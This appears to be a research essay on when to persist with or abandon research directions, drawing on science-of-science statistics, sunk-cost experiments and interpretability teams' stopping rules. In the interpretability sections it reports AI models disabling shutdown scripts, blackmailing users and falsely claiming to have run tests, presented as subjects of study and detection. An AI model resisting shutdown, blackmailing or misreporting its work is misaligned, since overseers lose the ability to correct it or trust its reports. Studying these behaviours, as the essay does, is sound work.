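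In most of these cases, the early tests were poor at distinguishing a good direction from a bad one. Lashley's rats would have done badly with or without a local memory trace, and a study of 345 people would usually have found nothing whether or not a gene mattered. These researchers would have gained more from a better test than from either persisting with the direction or dropping it.

### Why the cases give no rate of revival

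Three of these five directions came back, but that does not mean 60% of all dropped directions do. People remember Altman because he turned out to be right. If the adult brain made no new neurons, his papers would be forgotten, and no historian would have picked them out as a case.

The size of this distortion depends on how much more likely people are to remember a revived direction than a dead one. In terms of odds,

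true odds of revival = odds among remembered cases / memory ratio

where the memory ratio is the chance that people remember a revived direction divided by the chance that they remember a dead one. Three revivals to two failures are odds of 1.5.

| Memory ratio | True share of directions revived |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 100 | 1.5% |

Nobody knows the memory ratio, so these five cases fit almost any rate at which dropped directions come back. Collecting more famous cases would not help, because they would have the same bias.

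The abandoned directions that people remember are also unusual. Memory transfer was a public sensation, and Caspi's paper became one of the most cited in its field. The typical abandoned direction is probably much more like one that three laboratories tried for two years and quietly dropped, leaving almost no trace.

Some directions were wrongly dropped and nobody has discovered the mistake yet. They create an error in the opposite direction, because we still count them as dead. In 1985, we would have counted Altman's work among them. We can't tell from the cases alone how far the two errors cancel out.

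The three revivals took between about 30 and 62 years, which is a further reason for caution. Even if a high share of dropped directions eventually came back, that would matter little to a team that needs results within ten years. The wait may be shorter in interpretability, though, because researchers can already read and change every number in a network, whereas neuroscientists had to wait for ways to reach cells inside a living brain. The study of individual neurons in artificial networks came back into favour after only about three years.

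To estimate how often dropped directions come back, someone would have to choose the directions before knowing how they turned out. A historian could list every line of work in the programme of an old conference and trace what happened to each. Radomski and colleagues searched 162 old papers on ulcers, which shows that this kind of counting is practical for a single topic. Interpretability researchers could start such a list now, recording which directions teams drop, which results led them to stop, and what would make them look again.

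## Statistics and experiments on persisting and switching

Nobody has compiled a full list of dropped research directions, but researchers have analysed millions of papers, grant applications and business ventures without selecting them by outcome. These records show what usually happens to people who persist or switch. Finding out whether the same people would have done better with the opposite choice usually takes an experiment.

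### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured how far researchers had moved from their earlier work in about 26 million papers and 1.7 million patents. For papers, they compared the journals a new paper cites with the journals its author had cited before. If r lists how often the new paper cites each journal, and R does the same for the earlier papers, then

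size of pivot = 1 − (r · R) / (‖r‖ ‖R‖)

A researcher's pivot is 0 if they cite the same mix of journals as before and 1 if the old and new journals don't overlap. Someone who used to cite journals A and B equally, and now cites B and C equally, has a pivot of 0.5.

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Papers with the smallest pivots were hits 7.4% of the time, and those with the largest pivots 2.2% of the time. They found a similar penalty in nearly every field, and it grew over five decades.

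Some of this gap could arise because people tend to pivot when their work is already going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at outside events that made researchers change direction. When journals retracted other scientists' papers, researchers who had built on those papers moved further from their earlier work, and their impact fell. During the COVID-19 pandemic, papers on the virus by researchers from distant fields did worse than papers by those who had worked on something closer. Moving a long way therefore does seem to reduce the impact of a researcher's work.

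The penalty still does not show that any particular pivot was a mistake. A researcher has to compare pivoting with the future prospects of the old direction, which may have declined. If a direction is so nearly exhausted that the next paper in it has a 1% chance of being a hit, even the largest kind of pivot, with a 2.2% chance, would more than double the researcher's chance of a hit. The researchers affected by retractions may have been in this position, because staying meant building on a result that others no longer trusted.

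The measure also does a poor job of capturing changes of method within a field. A team that moves from sparse autoencoders to linear probes will keep citing much the same conferences and journals, so the measure will barely count the move as a pivot. The penalty is more relevant to leaving interpretability altogether.

In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a referee of an earlier version of the study thought that Hill and colleagues had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, and that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result. If researchers mainly learn the subject while writing their first paper in a new area, the benefit may come with later papers, which the study's measure would count as small pivots.

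Some of the penalty probably comes from how other people judge newcomers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty for changing discipline even in admissions to doctoral programmes, where applicants have little expertise or reputation to lose. A recommendation from someone who had published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of this penalty. But admitted students who had changed discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to have exceptional impact later, so the committees' doubts may have had some basis.

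### When the whole field changes direction

The results look quite different in machine learning, which changed direction suddenly after the neural network AlexNet won attention in 2012. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences in the decade before 2013, tracking their papers at the same conferences until 2022. They scored persistence from 0 to 100 by how closely the text of each year's papers resembled the author's earlier ones. They measured a paper's impact by its citation rank among all papers at the same conference that year.

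After 2013, a researcher whose persistence was ten points higher published about 0.28 more papers a year, but the papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in impact. This effect is small, and the model explained only about 3% of the variation in impact even with past results and collaborators included.

The loss of impact was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and then grew, so researchers who compared results two years after the change would have seen no reason to switch. Bao and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of the loss to the old topics becoming less popular. Persistent researchers were also cited less than other people working on the same topic in the same year.

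A second comparison gives weaker support. It paired 926 persistent researchers with 926 less persistent ones who had similar records before 2013. The persistent ones published about 0.84 more papers a year, and their impact was only about one percentile point lower, a difference that could easily be chance. When Bao and colleagues multiplied the number of papers by their average rank, the total rose with persistence. The conclusion therefore depends on whether a researcher wants more impact per paper or a larger total.

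Before 2012, most machine learning researchers thought that deep neural networks needed too much computation to be practical. Researchers who had persisted with work close to deep learning had less need to change direction when the field did, and they published more afterwards. In 2012, someone with a high persistence score could have been one of these researchers or someone whose methods were about to go out of fashion.

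These results are compatible with the pivot penalty. Bao and colleagues studied machine learning researchers who kept publishing at the same conferences while moving their work towards what the field was coming to value. Many of the pivots that Hill and colleagues measured took people into areas where others knew much more. An interpretability team that changes method is more like the machine learning researchers, if it can tell which way the field is going.

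### How repeated failures differ

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, studied people and groups who failed several times in a row. They used three very different sets of records:

- 776,721 applications for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health, by 139,091 scientists. Success meant getting the money.
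- 58,111 start-up companies with venture capital. Success meant a stock market listing or a high-value sale within five years of the first investment.
- 170,350 attacks by 3,178 terrorist organisations. Success, from the attackers' point of view, meant killing at least one person.

One study compared people who eventually succeeded with people who failed and then made no further attempt for at least five years. The two groups had failed about the same number of times. Among people with many failures, the two groups' first attempts were also about equally good. The number of failures or the quality of the first attempt would therefore have helped little in telling the groups apart.

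The difference lay in what happened between attempts. Those who later succeeded improved from their first attempt to their second, while the others did not, though for grants the improvement was too small to rule out chance. They also tried again sooner each time. The gap between failures shrank roughly as

Tₙ = n^(−γ)

where Tₙ is the gap after the nth failure as a fraction of the first gap, and γ measures how quickly the gaps shrink. With an invented γ of 0.3 and a first gap of 12 months, the second gap would be 9.7 months and the fourth 7.9. For those who never succeeded, the gaps showed no such trend.

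Yin and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Each attempt has many parts, such as the budget and the preliminary data in a grant application, and each part has a quality between 0 and 1. For every part, the applicant either reuses the best version from the last k attempts or writes a new one of random quality. The chance of writing a new one is

p = (1 − x)^α

where x is the quality of the best remembered version and α controls how readily the applicant keeps what already works. With α = 0.6, a part with a quality of 0.9 still has a 25% chance of being rewritten each time, and the new version will probably be worse. An applicant who remembers only the last attempt then loses the good version. One who remembers the last two can go back to it, unless they rewrite the part twice in a row.

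This small difference has a large effect over many attempts. Applicants improve steadily only if k is above 1/α, which is 1.67 here, so remembering two attempts is enough but one is not. Remembering more than three does not further increase the long-run rate of improvement. Applicants who fail to improve work at least as much as the others and make more changes, including to parts that were already good.

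The timing of the first three failures alone predicted who would eventually get a grant, with an AUROC of almost 0.7. If the scores of people who did and didn't get one follow bell curves of the same width, and a funder sets the cutoff halfway between the two averages, a bad score has a likelihood ratio of about 0.55. It would lower a 30% chance of success to 19%, so it is slightly weaker evidence than the single failed test in the earlier example. A bad score would be a good reason to look more closely at a project, but rarely enough reason to end it.

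Slow progress may also be an early sign of giving up rather than a cause of failure, because someone who is losing interest will take longer to try again and put less into the next attempt. Yin and colleagues consider whether the unsuccessful group was spending its effort elsewhere, and think this unlikely in these three fields. But they cannot show what would have happened if the people who stopped had carried on, or that a team would do better just by repeating its attempts faster.

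A team that builds successive versions of a method is in a fairly similar position to a grant applicant, as long as it judges each version by the same test. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether the versions are improving.

### Papers that wait decades for recognition

A direction can also look like a failure because other scientists have not yet found a use for it. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) looked for papers that attracted little notice for years and then became influential. They analysed 22.4 million papers published in all the sciences over more than a century.

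To score a paper, they draw a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year. They then add up how far the paper fell below the line in each year:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores 0. One with no citations for ten years and then 20 in its best year scores 90. If the same peak came after 20 years without citations, the score would be 190.

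The scores vary continuously, with no natural boundary between ordinary papers and neglected ones, and Ke and colleagues conclude that delayed recognition is far from exceptional. But most delays are modest. Only about 1% of papers score above 33, which is roughly the score of a paper with no citations for ten years and then seven in its best year.

The 15 most extreme papers went much longer, between 46 and 101 years, before their citations took off. One is Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal components, a method that researchers have since used to study the activations of neural networks. Its citations took off in 2002. Another is a 1958 paper on making graphite oxide, whose citations took off in 2007. For about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines.

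Unlike the famous cases from neuroscience, these figures include ordinary papers that never woke up. But they leave out the 12.8 million papers in the database with no citations, more than a third of the total. Thirteen of the top 15 woke between 1994 and 2007, near the end of the data, when far more papers were being published and an old paper could collect more citations in a year. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that comparing papers of different ages can be misleading.

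Research on an idea can also continue while the original paper goes uncited. Scientists used principal components for decades before 2002, often without citing Pearson. The study therefore shows that early citations are a poor measure of lasting value, but not how often researchers stop working on a good idea. It also suggests that a team leaving a direction should publish its methods and data in a form that people in other fields can use, since those people are the most likely to revive the work.

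### Stricter selection at AstraZeneca

Drug companies have to stop most of their projects, and AstraZeneca tried to get better at it. Between 2005 and 2010, its success rates were below the industry average in most phases of clinical trials. In 2011 it began to judge each project by whether it had the right biological target, reached the right tissue, was safe enough, suited an identifiable group of patients, and had commercial potential. AstraZeneca (2021) reports that the share of its drug candidates that got through the last main stage of clinical trials rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

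The company also started far fewer projects. Senchaudhuri's *Maximizing Preclinical Knowledge for Optimal R&D* reports that new discovery programmes fell from 287 in the first period to 76 in the second, or from about 48 a year to 15. Senchaudhuri wrote for Cytel, which sells software for such decisions and developed an early version with AstraZeneca's scientists. The new approach included rules for when a project should go ahead and interim analyses that could stop a trial for futility.

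Several other things changed at the same time:

- Backup programmes, which develop a second drug in case the first fails, fell from 28% of the portfolio to less than 7%. If the biological target is wrong, the backup fails too, so having fewer backups can raise the success rate without any improvement in the remaining drugs.
- AstraZeneca matched drugs to particular patients in 90% of its projects by 2021, compared with 10% in 2009. Senchaudhuri gives a success rate of 62% for trials that selected patients in advance and 44% for those that did not.
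- The company used more genetic evidence to choose targets, and better laboratory tests to choose doses and detect harm.

Nobody can separate the effect of earlier stopping from these changes. The company had also started from an unusually bad period, so some improvement was likely anyway. Few drugs could go through every stage in the five years from 2012 to 2016, so the 19% presumably combines results from different drugs at different stages.

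A company's success rate can also rise while it mistakenly stops good projects. Suppose a company has 100 drugs it could test, of which four would succeed. If it screens them more strictly and tests only 16, including three of those four, its success rate rises from 4% to 19%, but it loses a quarter of its successful drugs. Saving the cost of 84 trials may still make this worthwhile, but the success rate alone isn't enough to tell. To find its mistaken stops, AstraZeneca would have had to track the projects it rejected, for example by checking whether other companies succeeded with the same targets.

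BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) points out that the figures cover well-established targets and conventional drug types, and that novel biology would be a more informative test. Interpretability is closer to novel biology because it too has few finished projects that could show which early signs predict failure.

### Experiments on sunk costs

Records like these cannot show whether people persist because they expect to succeed or because they do not want to admit a mistake. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Barry Staw (1976) separated these motives with an experiment on 240 business students, who each played a company executive. Half of them gave $10 million of research money to one of the company's two divisions, learned that it had done well or badly over the next five years, and then split another $20 million between the two. The others made only the second decision, after reading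 which division another executive had chosen and how it had done.

| Average given to the previously chosen division | It had done badly | It had done well |
|---|---|---|
| The student had chosen it | $13.1 million | $9.2 million |
| Someone else had chosen it | $9.4 million | $8.4 million |

Students who had not made the first choice gave the struggling division $3.7 million less than students who had, although both groups saw the same figures. Responsibility for the earlier decision therefore made people invest more after a failure. The experiment does not show which amount was right, since a struggling division may need the money most, and the students had no real money or career at stake.

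Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested the effect of past spending more directly. In one hypothetical case, a company is developing a plane that radar cannot detect, and a rival has just started selling a better one. When people read that the company had already spent 90% of its $10 million budget, 85% would spend the last $1 million to finish. When they read that the company had not started, 17% would spend $1 million on the same plane.

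"The Psychology of Sunk Cost" also reports a field experiment in which a theatre gave random discounts to some buyers of season tickets. Those who paid full price went to an average of about 4.1 plays in the first half of the season, compared with 3.3 for those who paid less. The difference had faded by the second half, so the effect of past spending may weaken with time.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combined more than three decades of research on people's tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action. On average, people put more in when they had already invested more and when they were responsible for the original choice. Much of this research uses invented business cases in which the experimenter decides that the project is failing. Researchers working on a real project often cannot be sure that it is failing, which gives them more room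 to defend a decision they would rather not reverse.

### A coin toss for people who cannot decide

Steven Levitt (2021) studied real decisions in *Heads or Tails* by having website visitors toss a virtual coin when they were undecided about a change, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship. Heads meant making the change and tails meant not making it. The site recorded more than 20,000 tosses, and Levitt asked people two and six months later what they had done and how happy they were.

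Many people ignored the coin, and those who chose to obey it may have differed from those who did not. Levitt therefore compared everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails, and calculated

effect of changing = (difference in average happiness) / (difference in share who changed)

Suppose the share of people who made the change was 20 percentage points higher after heads than after tails, and the heads group was 0.4 points happier on average. The effect on people who changed because of the coin flip would be 0.4/0.2, or 2 points.

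For important decisions, Levitt's own estimate was that changing raised happiness after six months by about two points on a ten-point scale. Undecided people expect the two options to be about equally good. If they were right, the coin should have made no difference on average. Changing made them happier, which suggests that they had been too cautious about it and that many had waited too long.

The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because people reported their own happiness and many did not answer the later surveys. The result also applies only to people undecided enough to let a coin influence them, not to those who had good reasons to stay. A researcher may also be happier after leaving a frustrating project even if the project would have produced something valuable.

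A research funder with many evenly balanced decisions could use this method, drawing lots to choose which projects continue and comparing what the two groups of researchers produce over the next few years. Unlike a record of famous revivals, this would give a direct estimate of whether the funder usually stops projects too early or too late. A single interpretability team makes too few such decisions to learn much this way, but several laboratories could pool theirs.

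### Creative work that people give up too soon

*People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance* (Brian Lucas and Loran Nordgren, 2015) reports the opposite error. In one of its seven studies, 24 students spent ten minutes thinking of dishes for a Thanksgiving dinner. They then predicted how many more they could think of in another ten minutes, and continued for that long. On average, they expected about 10 more ideas but had about 15.

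Experienced comedians made the same kind of mistake when they had to write endings for a comic scene, so a lack of practice does not explain it. Lucas and Nordgren think the feeling of difficulty misleads people. Ideas come less easily after the first few minutes, and people take this as a sign that they are running out of ideas.

The same thing could easily happen to a team trying to repair a method. Its first few ideas for better training data come quickly but don't work, the next ones are harder to find, and the team concludes that nothing is left to try. But almost any extra effort by the students produced another dish, whereas a team can produce many new ideas without fixing a flawed method. The experiments also show only that people underestimate the results of more work, not that the extra work is a better use of time than something else.

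### Which conditions resemble a research team's

The studies disagree about the usual error partly because they test different decisions.

| Evidence | Error it suggests | When a research team is in a similar position |
|---|---|---|
| Staw; Arkes and Blumer | Stopping too late | The people who chose the direction also decide its budget |
| Levitt | Stopping too late | The team has been undecided for a long time |
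| Bao and colleagues | Changing too slowly, if impact per paper matters most | The field has found a clearly better approach |
| Lucas and Nordgren | Stopping too early | The team is looking for ways to repair a method, and ideas have become harder to find |
| Hill and colleagues | Neither, but moving far is costly | The team would have to leave its field |

Staw's conditions are common in interpretability, where senior researchers often build their reputation on a method and then decide how many people should work on it. But researchers can overcome sunk costs, as the Google DeepMind team did when it moved away from sparse autoencoders despite its long investment in them. The team's delay may not have been a sunk-cost effect, because it had few discouraging results until it ran practical tests.

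Levitt's result is harder to apply, because an undecided person and an undecided team can be stuck for different reasons. Someone who has thought about leaving a job for a year probably knows most of the relevant facts. A team that has run two ambiguous tests may be undecided because it lacks evidence, and then another test could be worth more than a quick decision. If the team has already run the most informative tests it has the resources to run and is still evenly split, it is more like Levitt's participants.

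A team can give up too early and persist too long at the same time, because it makes decisions at different scales. Researchers may abandon a repair after an afternoon because it feels difficult, while the leader who started the project may keep funding it for another year. The team would then spend a long time on the direction without testing it fairly. Neither general advice to persist nor general advice to quit would correct both mistakes. The team would do better to spend longer on each promising repair and have someone who did not choose the direction review its budget.

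## Stopping rules that interpretability researchers propose

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published rules for its own projects that include an outside review of this kind. The team also explained at the time why it had moved away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Most of the rules govern a single approach to a problem rather than a whole research direction.

1. Choose a proxy task tied to the real goal. Success on the task should make the team more confident that it is getting closer to that goal.
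2. Spend a few days on simple methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a linear probe.
3. Fix the length of any open-ended exploration before it starts.
4. Look for signs of life within about two weeks, and drop the approach if there are none.
5. Review the work when the time is up, ideally with someone from outside the project.
6. Extend the exploration once at most, again for a fixed period.

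In an open-ended project, researchers can choose the proxy task at the end, once they have an idea to test. A single prediction is enough, as long as it concerns more than interpretability's own concepts. Finding a feature that seems to represent awareness of being tested is weak evidence, while showing that adding a pattern to the model's activations changes how often it blackmails someone is better evidence.

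The rules exist mainly because researchers easily fool themselves. The team thinks curiosity produces good ideas but also draws people into satisfying but unimportant problems. It also admits to a bias towards elaborate methods. Nanda argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that most possible projects lead nowhere, so researchers need something that helps them abandon those projects quickly.

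One investigation shows why the team tries simple methods first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and the team ended the investigation. Confusion may not explain the behaviour in other models, since another group found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction.

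### An imaginary project

Suppose two researchers want to detect when future models lie about their own work. As a proxy, they try to catch a current coding model falsely reporting that it has run its tests. Many such reports could be honest mistakes, so the researchers keep only those where the model's written reasoning shows that it knew the report was false. They then hide that reasoning from every detector, to imitate a future model that doesn't write its reasoning down.

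The researchers spend three days on simple methods. A second model that reads the transcripts catches 55% of the false reports, and a linear probe catches 80% with the same number of false alarms. If the probe had caught 99%, they would have used it and stopped. But the probe misses many false reports in long sessions, so they give themselves two weeks to try a new kind of SAE that covers a whole session.

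After two weeks, the new method catches 81%, which is no real improvement, but its features suggest that the model lies more often when the user has mentioned a deadline. A colleague from another team points out that this is easy to check, and they agree to spend one extra week on it. If removing the deadline from the prompt makes false reports much rarer, they have learned something about the model, even though their detector is no better than a probe. If it makes no difference, they drop the method.

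Researchers who abandon a method can still keep working on the same problem. In one project that the DeepMind team supervised, researchers wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading clue that was present in all of its training data. They kept the same task while trying several methods that failed before finding one that worked.

### The exceptions the team allows

Google DeepMind calls two weeks an aggressive target and says that the right period depends on how long the experiments take, how much they cost and how many people are involved. Work on new model architectures needs longer. If current models offer only very poor proxy tasks, the team would usually pause and wait for better models. Its members disagree about how much undirected research to do, but they agree that some people in the field should do it.

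The team mainly advises extending an exploration only once, but when it answers objections, it relaxes this and says people can continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress. Signs of progress are a reasonable condition, but having more ideas is a weak one because a determined researcher nearly always has another.

### Lindsey's practice

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works in a similar way but puts less weight on proxy tasks. According to Google DeepMind, the team starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries many things until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

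The team's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how a sign of progress can be a bad target. The work began when researchers steered the model towards thinking it was in real use and found that it blackmailed people more often. This suggested they had found something, but aiming for more blackmail would have been a mistake because they wanted an undistorted measure of how often the model misbehaves. A narrower target, stopping the model from mentioning that it was being tested, would also have misled them, because several steering patterns did this without leading to blackmail.

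In another project, researchers started by asking what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They spent a month or two without a clear goal before noticing that the main way the model's activations varied seemed to track this character. That gave them a task, to test whether holding that pattern at a high level made the model harder to jailbreak. A two-week limit with one two-week extension might have ended the project before they found anything.

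Google DeepMind accepts that Lindsey's team has good reasons to relax the rules. The team is often among the first to study the internals of a new model, where there is a lot to find, and it has unusually good judgement about which leads to follow. Few other researchers have both advantages. These examples are also successes, and a fair test would need to include the explorations that found nothing.

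### Discoveries that nobody could justify in advance

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in a comment that asking for a path to impact steers people away from the most important discoveries. Ngo asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin, before inventing their theories, trying to predict how those theories would change the world and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a similar argument from the history of the telescope. Merchants and soldiers valued telescopes for spotting distant ships, and there was no practical reason to point one at the sky. Galileo did so anyway and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader replied that Galileo was not idly curious, because he hoped to clarify the great scientific disputes of his time. Bau agreed and revised the essay.

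These examples count more against demanding a practical purpose than against time limits. Pointing an existing telescope at the sky takes little time, so Galileo could have done it within a fixed period of exploration. But Google DeepMind also advises people to explore where useful findings are likely, and holds work on small or artificial models to a higher standard. That could discourage good research. For example, the strongest evidence for readable neurons in Cammarata's October 2026 essay came from his retraining of InceptionV1, an image network from 2014.

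Google DeepMind had expected this kind of objection and concedes that it might be right. It replies that the hard part is working out which ideas are great, not persevering with them. It describes the two-week limit as a point at which people should make a deliberate decision to continue rather than drift on. It also expects the field to do too much curiosity-driven work, because many researchers enjoy that work most, but finds it hard to tell how many people pursue full reverse-engineering.

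Rohin Shah, whom the team credits with influencing its views, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Neither side has a count that could settle this, and a few famous successes are not enough to settle it.

### Patience with hard problems

In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a few failed attempts are weak evidence of how hard a problem is. In his experience, people often fail at first and then solve the problem with ten years of effort. He was talking about AI safety in general, but the argument also applies to interpretability.

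Chris Olah recalls that his first three years or so of trying to understand neural networks involved many false starts, such as visualising very small networks. He then became excited about DeepDream, a technique that exaggerates the patterns a network detects in an image, but needed about two more years to see how to use it as a scientific tool. In 2013, he says, many people thought understanding image networks was impossible.

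Olah's optimism also rests on the progress he has made since then, so he is not asking people to persist without progress. He admits the beauty of the partial answers motivates him more than optimism does. He abandoned several approaches along the way, so his history supports patience with a problem more than with a method. A two-week limit on each approach could have saved him time, but applying it to the whole subject would have been a mistake.

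Christiano's remark describes problems that people eventually solved, so it is subject to survivorship bias. In the same interview, he guessed that many solvable problems about algorithms take only about a year. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes the Alignment Research Center's attempt to find mechanistic explanations of neural networks automatically, and gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals. He calls the bet "specific and falsifiable" and thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

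Researchers can also look for progress that has no practical use yet. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao compares a 2022 circuit of over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, with recent circuits for roughly similar behaviours that need only about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is imperfect because Gao's team trained new models to have simple circuits, but a team could still treat a large, steady improvement like this as an encouraging sign. A commenter on Gao's essay thinks "promising" should mean that a direction could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour. Slow directions can count as promising under that definition, but hardly any early result could show that a direction is not.

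### What each rule assumes

Each rule makes one kind of mistaken continuation less likely, at the risk of a mistaken stop.

| Rule | Mistaken continuation it prevents | Mistaken stop it risks | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy task | Improving a score that means little | Dropping a method that becomes useful only when nearly complete | Partial progress already helps with some task |
| Simple methods first | Building something elaborate that adds nothing | Dropping a method that would win on harder tasks | Simple methods will keep working |
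| Two-week limit | Drifting for months | Dropping a good but slow approach | Good approaches show something within weeks |
| Outside review | Defending one's own choice | Dropping work that the reviewer doesn't understand | An outsider can recognise early progress |
| One extension | Repeatedly asking for a little more time | Stopping just before a result | A second silent period is a bad sign |

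A proxy task can also lead researchers to continue with a direction they should abandon. *Balancing rigor and utility a review of a pragmatic vision* warns that the more people optimise a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the real goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such admissions but fail against a model that deceives strategically. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways a task could mislead them.

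*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to simple methods on the grounds that interpretability methods take extra work but have to compete with methods that don't look inside the model. Researchers then keep whatever work wins the comparison, even if it explains nothing. This is a good objection when the purpose is understanding, but a team can partly answer it by choosing a task that requires understanding, such as uncovering a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

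The two-week limit depends most on how fast good approaches show results. Suppose 30% of approaches are good, and a good one is equally likely to show its first sign of life in any week of work. Bad ones never show any. If the average wait for a good approach is m weeks, the chance that it shows something within t weeks is

1 − e^(−t/m)

The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for a team that has to look for a new idea whenever it stops, with an assumed search time of one week.

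| Average wait for a good approach | Shows something within 2 weeks | Within 4 weeks | Chance it is good after 4 weeks of nothing | Best time to give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 63% | 86% | 5% | 2.0 weeks |
| 6 weeks | 28% | 49% | 18% | 3.7 weeks |
| 26 weeks | 7% | 14% | 27% | 8.2 weeks |

A two-week limit is about right if good approaches usually show results in two weeks. If they take about six weeks, as the project on the Assistant character did, a two-week limit with one extension is close to the best stopping time. If they take half a year, four weeks without results is almost no evidence that an approach is bad, and the team should wait about twice that long. Even then, it should give up on most approaches well before the average good one would show results, because most approaches are bad and finding a new one takes only a week.

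### Written criteria in 2026

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points to psychology as a model for interpretability. After many published findings turned out to be false, psychologists began registering their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Several interpretability studies from 2026 do the same.

- *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) set numerical thresholds before the analysis, which made failures "sharp instead of negotiable". Three of the project's most useful results came from this.
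- *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. The last category covers tests that failed their own validity checks, so a broken test counts neither for nor against the idea.
- *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) fixed its verdict rule in advance and ruled out stopping early or adding data because of the results. The outcome was the reverse of the prediction.
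- *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) wrote down what would follow if each threshold was missed. The first stage missed all three, and each failure determined the design of the next stage.

Rules like these make it harder to explain away a failure, but they apply only to single claims. A team can report every failure honestly and still move on to another stage each time, so it also needs a rule for when to abandon the whole direction.

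d3banjan (2026), in *Pre-Registration for Solo ML Researchers*, offers a template that includes a stopping rule. It is for people who work alone, with no colleague to ask why they changed the measure halfway through. In the example, a new way of compressing a model has to reduce the error by at least 15% compared with a baseline. The researcher also lists controls that should fail, such as replacing what the method has learned with random numbers. If a control succeeds, the result is inconclusive. A short program refuses to run the experiment if anyone has edited the file since the researcher locked it. If the stopping rule ends the project, the researcher has to write an account of why the idea failed. The first plan takes about 30 minutes to write.

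d3banjan reports that a rule of this kind ended a real compression project, whose results had looked marginal on 4 layers and became much worse on 16. But the rule in the template is very strict, because it stops the work if the method does worse than the baseline in any one of 12 combinations of layer and weight type. Suppose a good method has a 5% chance of looking worse in each combination through bad luck alone. If these chances are independent, the rule has a 46% chance of ending the project. A team can avoid this by requiring a clear loss, or losses in several combinations.

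### When another experiment costs very little

AI agents are making it easier to run one more experiment. Willison (2026) observes that trying something and failing takes less effort with coding agents, and that people find it easier to throw away code that took little work. He was writing about software for controlling home devices, but interpretability research also involves a lot of code. Goodfire's *you and your research agent* reports that all of the company's researchers and engineers use AI tools every day, and Christiano says in *Returning to ARC* that he is hiring someone to automate as much of the centre's work as possible.

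When tests cost less, teams should be less willing to stop without running one first. In the earlier example, a second test after one failure was worth about 1.03 to a team that would decide immediately afterward, so it is worth running at a cost of 0.5 but not at the earlier cost of 2.

They also make a single success less convincing. In that example, a good direction passed a test 60% of the time and a bad one 15%, so one pass had a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose an agent builds five versions of the method and tests each one independently. At least one version will pass 99% of the time if the direction is good and 56% if it is bad, so that result has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. If all five fail, the ratio is about 0.02, which is strong evidence against the direction. This evidence would be weaker in practice, because versions built by the same agent from the same data probably share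 faults. A team should record how many versions it tried and test the best one again on new data.

Agents also change what a two-week limit means, because a team can run many more experiments in that time. For a well-defined task, the team could set a maximum number of separately built versions as well as a deadline. Agents may help less with open-ended work like Lindsey's, where someone still has to notice that a result is interesting.

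### What a written criterion could contain

The imaginary team from earlier could write the following before it builds a larger version of its lie detector.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The new method will catch at least 10 percentage points more false reports than the baseline, with the same number of false alarms |
| Test data | 300 false reports and 300 true ones, from a model the team has not yet studied |
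| Baseline | The better of a linear probe and a second model that reads the transcript, with equal time spent on improving each method |
| Validity check | A probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance, or the test doesn't count |
| Date | 1 March 2027, or after three separately built versions, whichever comes first |
| Decision | A colleague from another team runs the test. If the prediction fails, the team stops work on the method and publishes the result |
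| Condition for reopening | The baseline catches less than 60% of false reports on a newer model, or another group's version passes this test |
| Next check | One named person repeats the baseline test every six months |

The amount of test data matters as much as the threshold. If both methods catch about 80% of false reports and make their mistakes independently, chance typically moves the measured gap between them by about 3 points with 300 false reports and about 10 points with 30. With only 30, the team could easily stop or continue because of luck.

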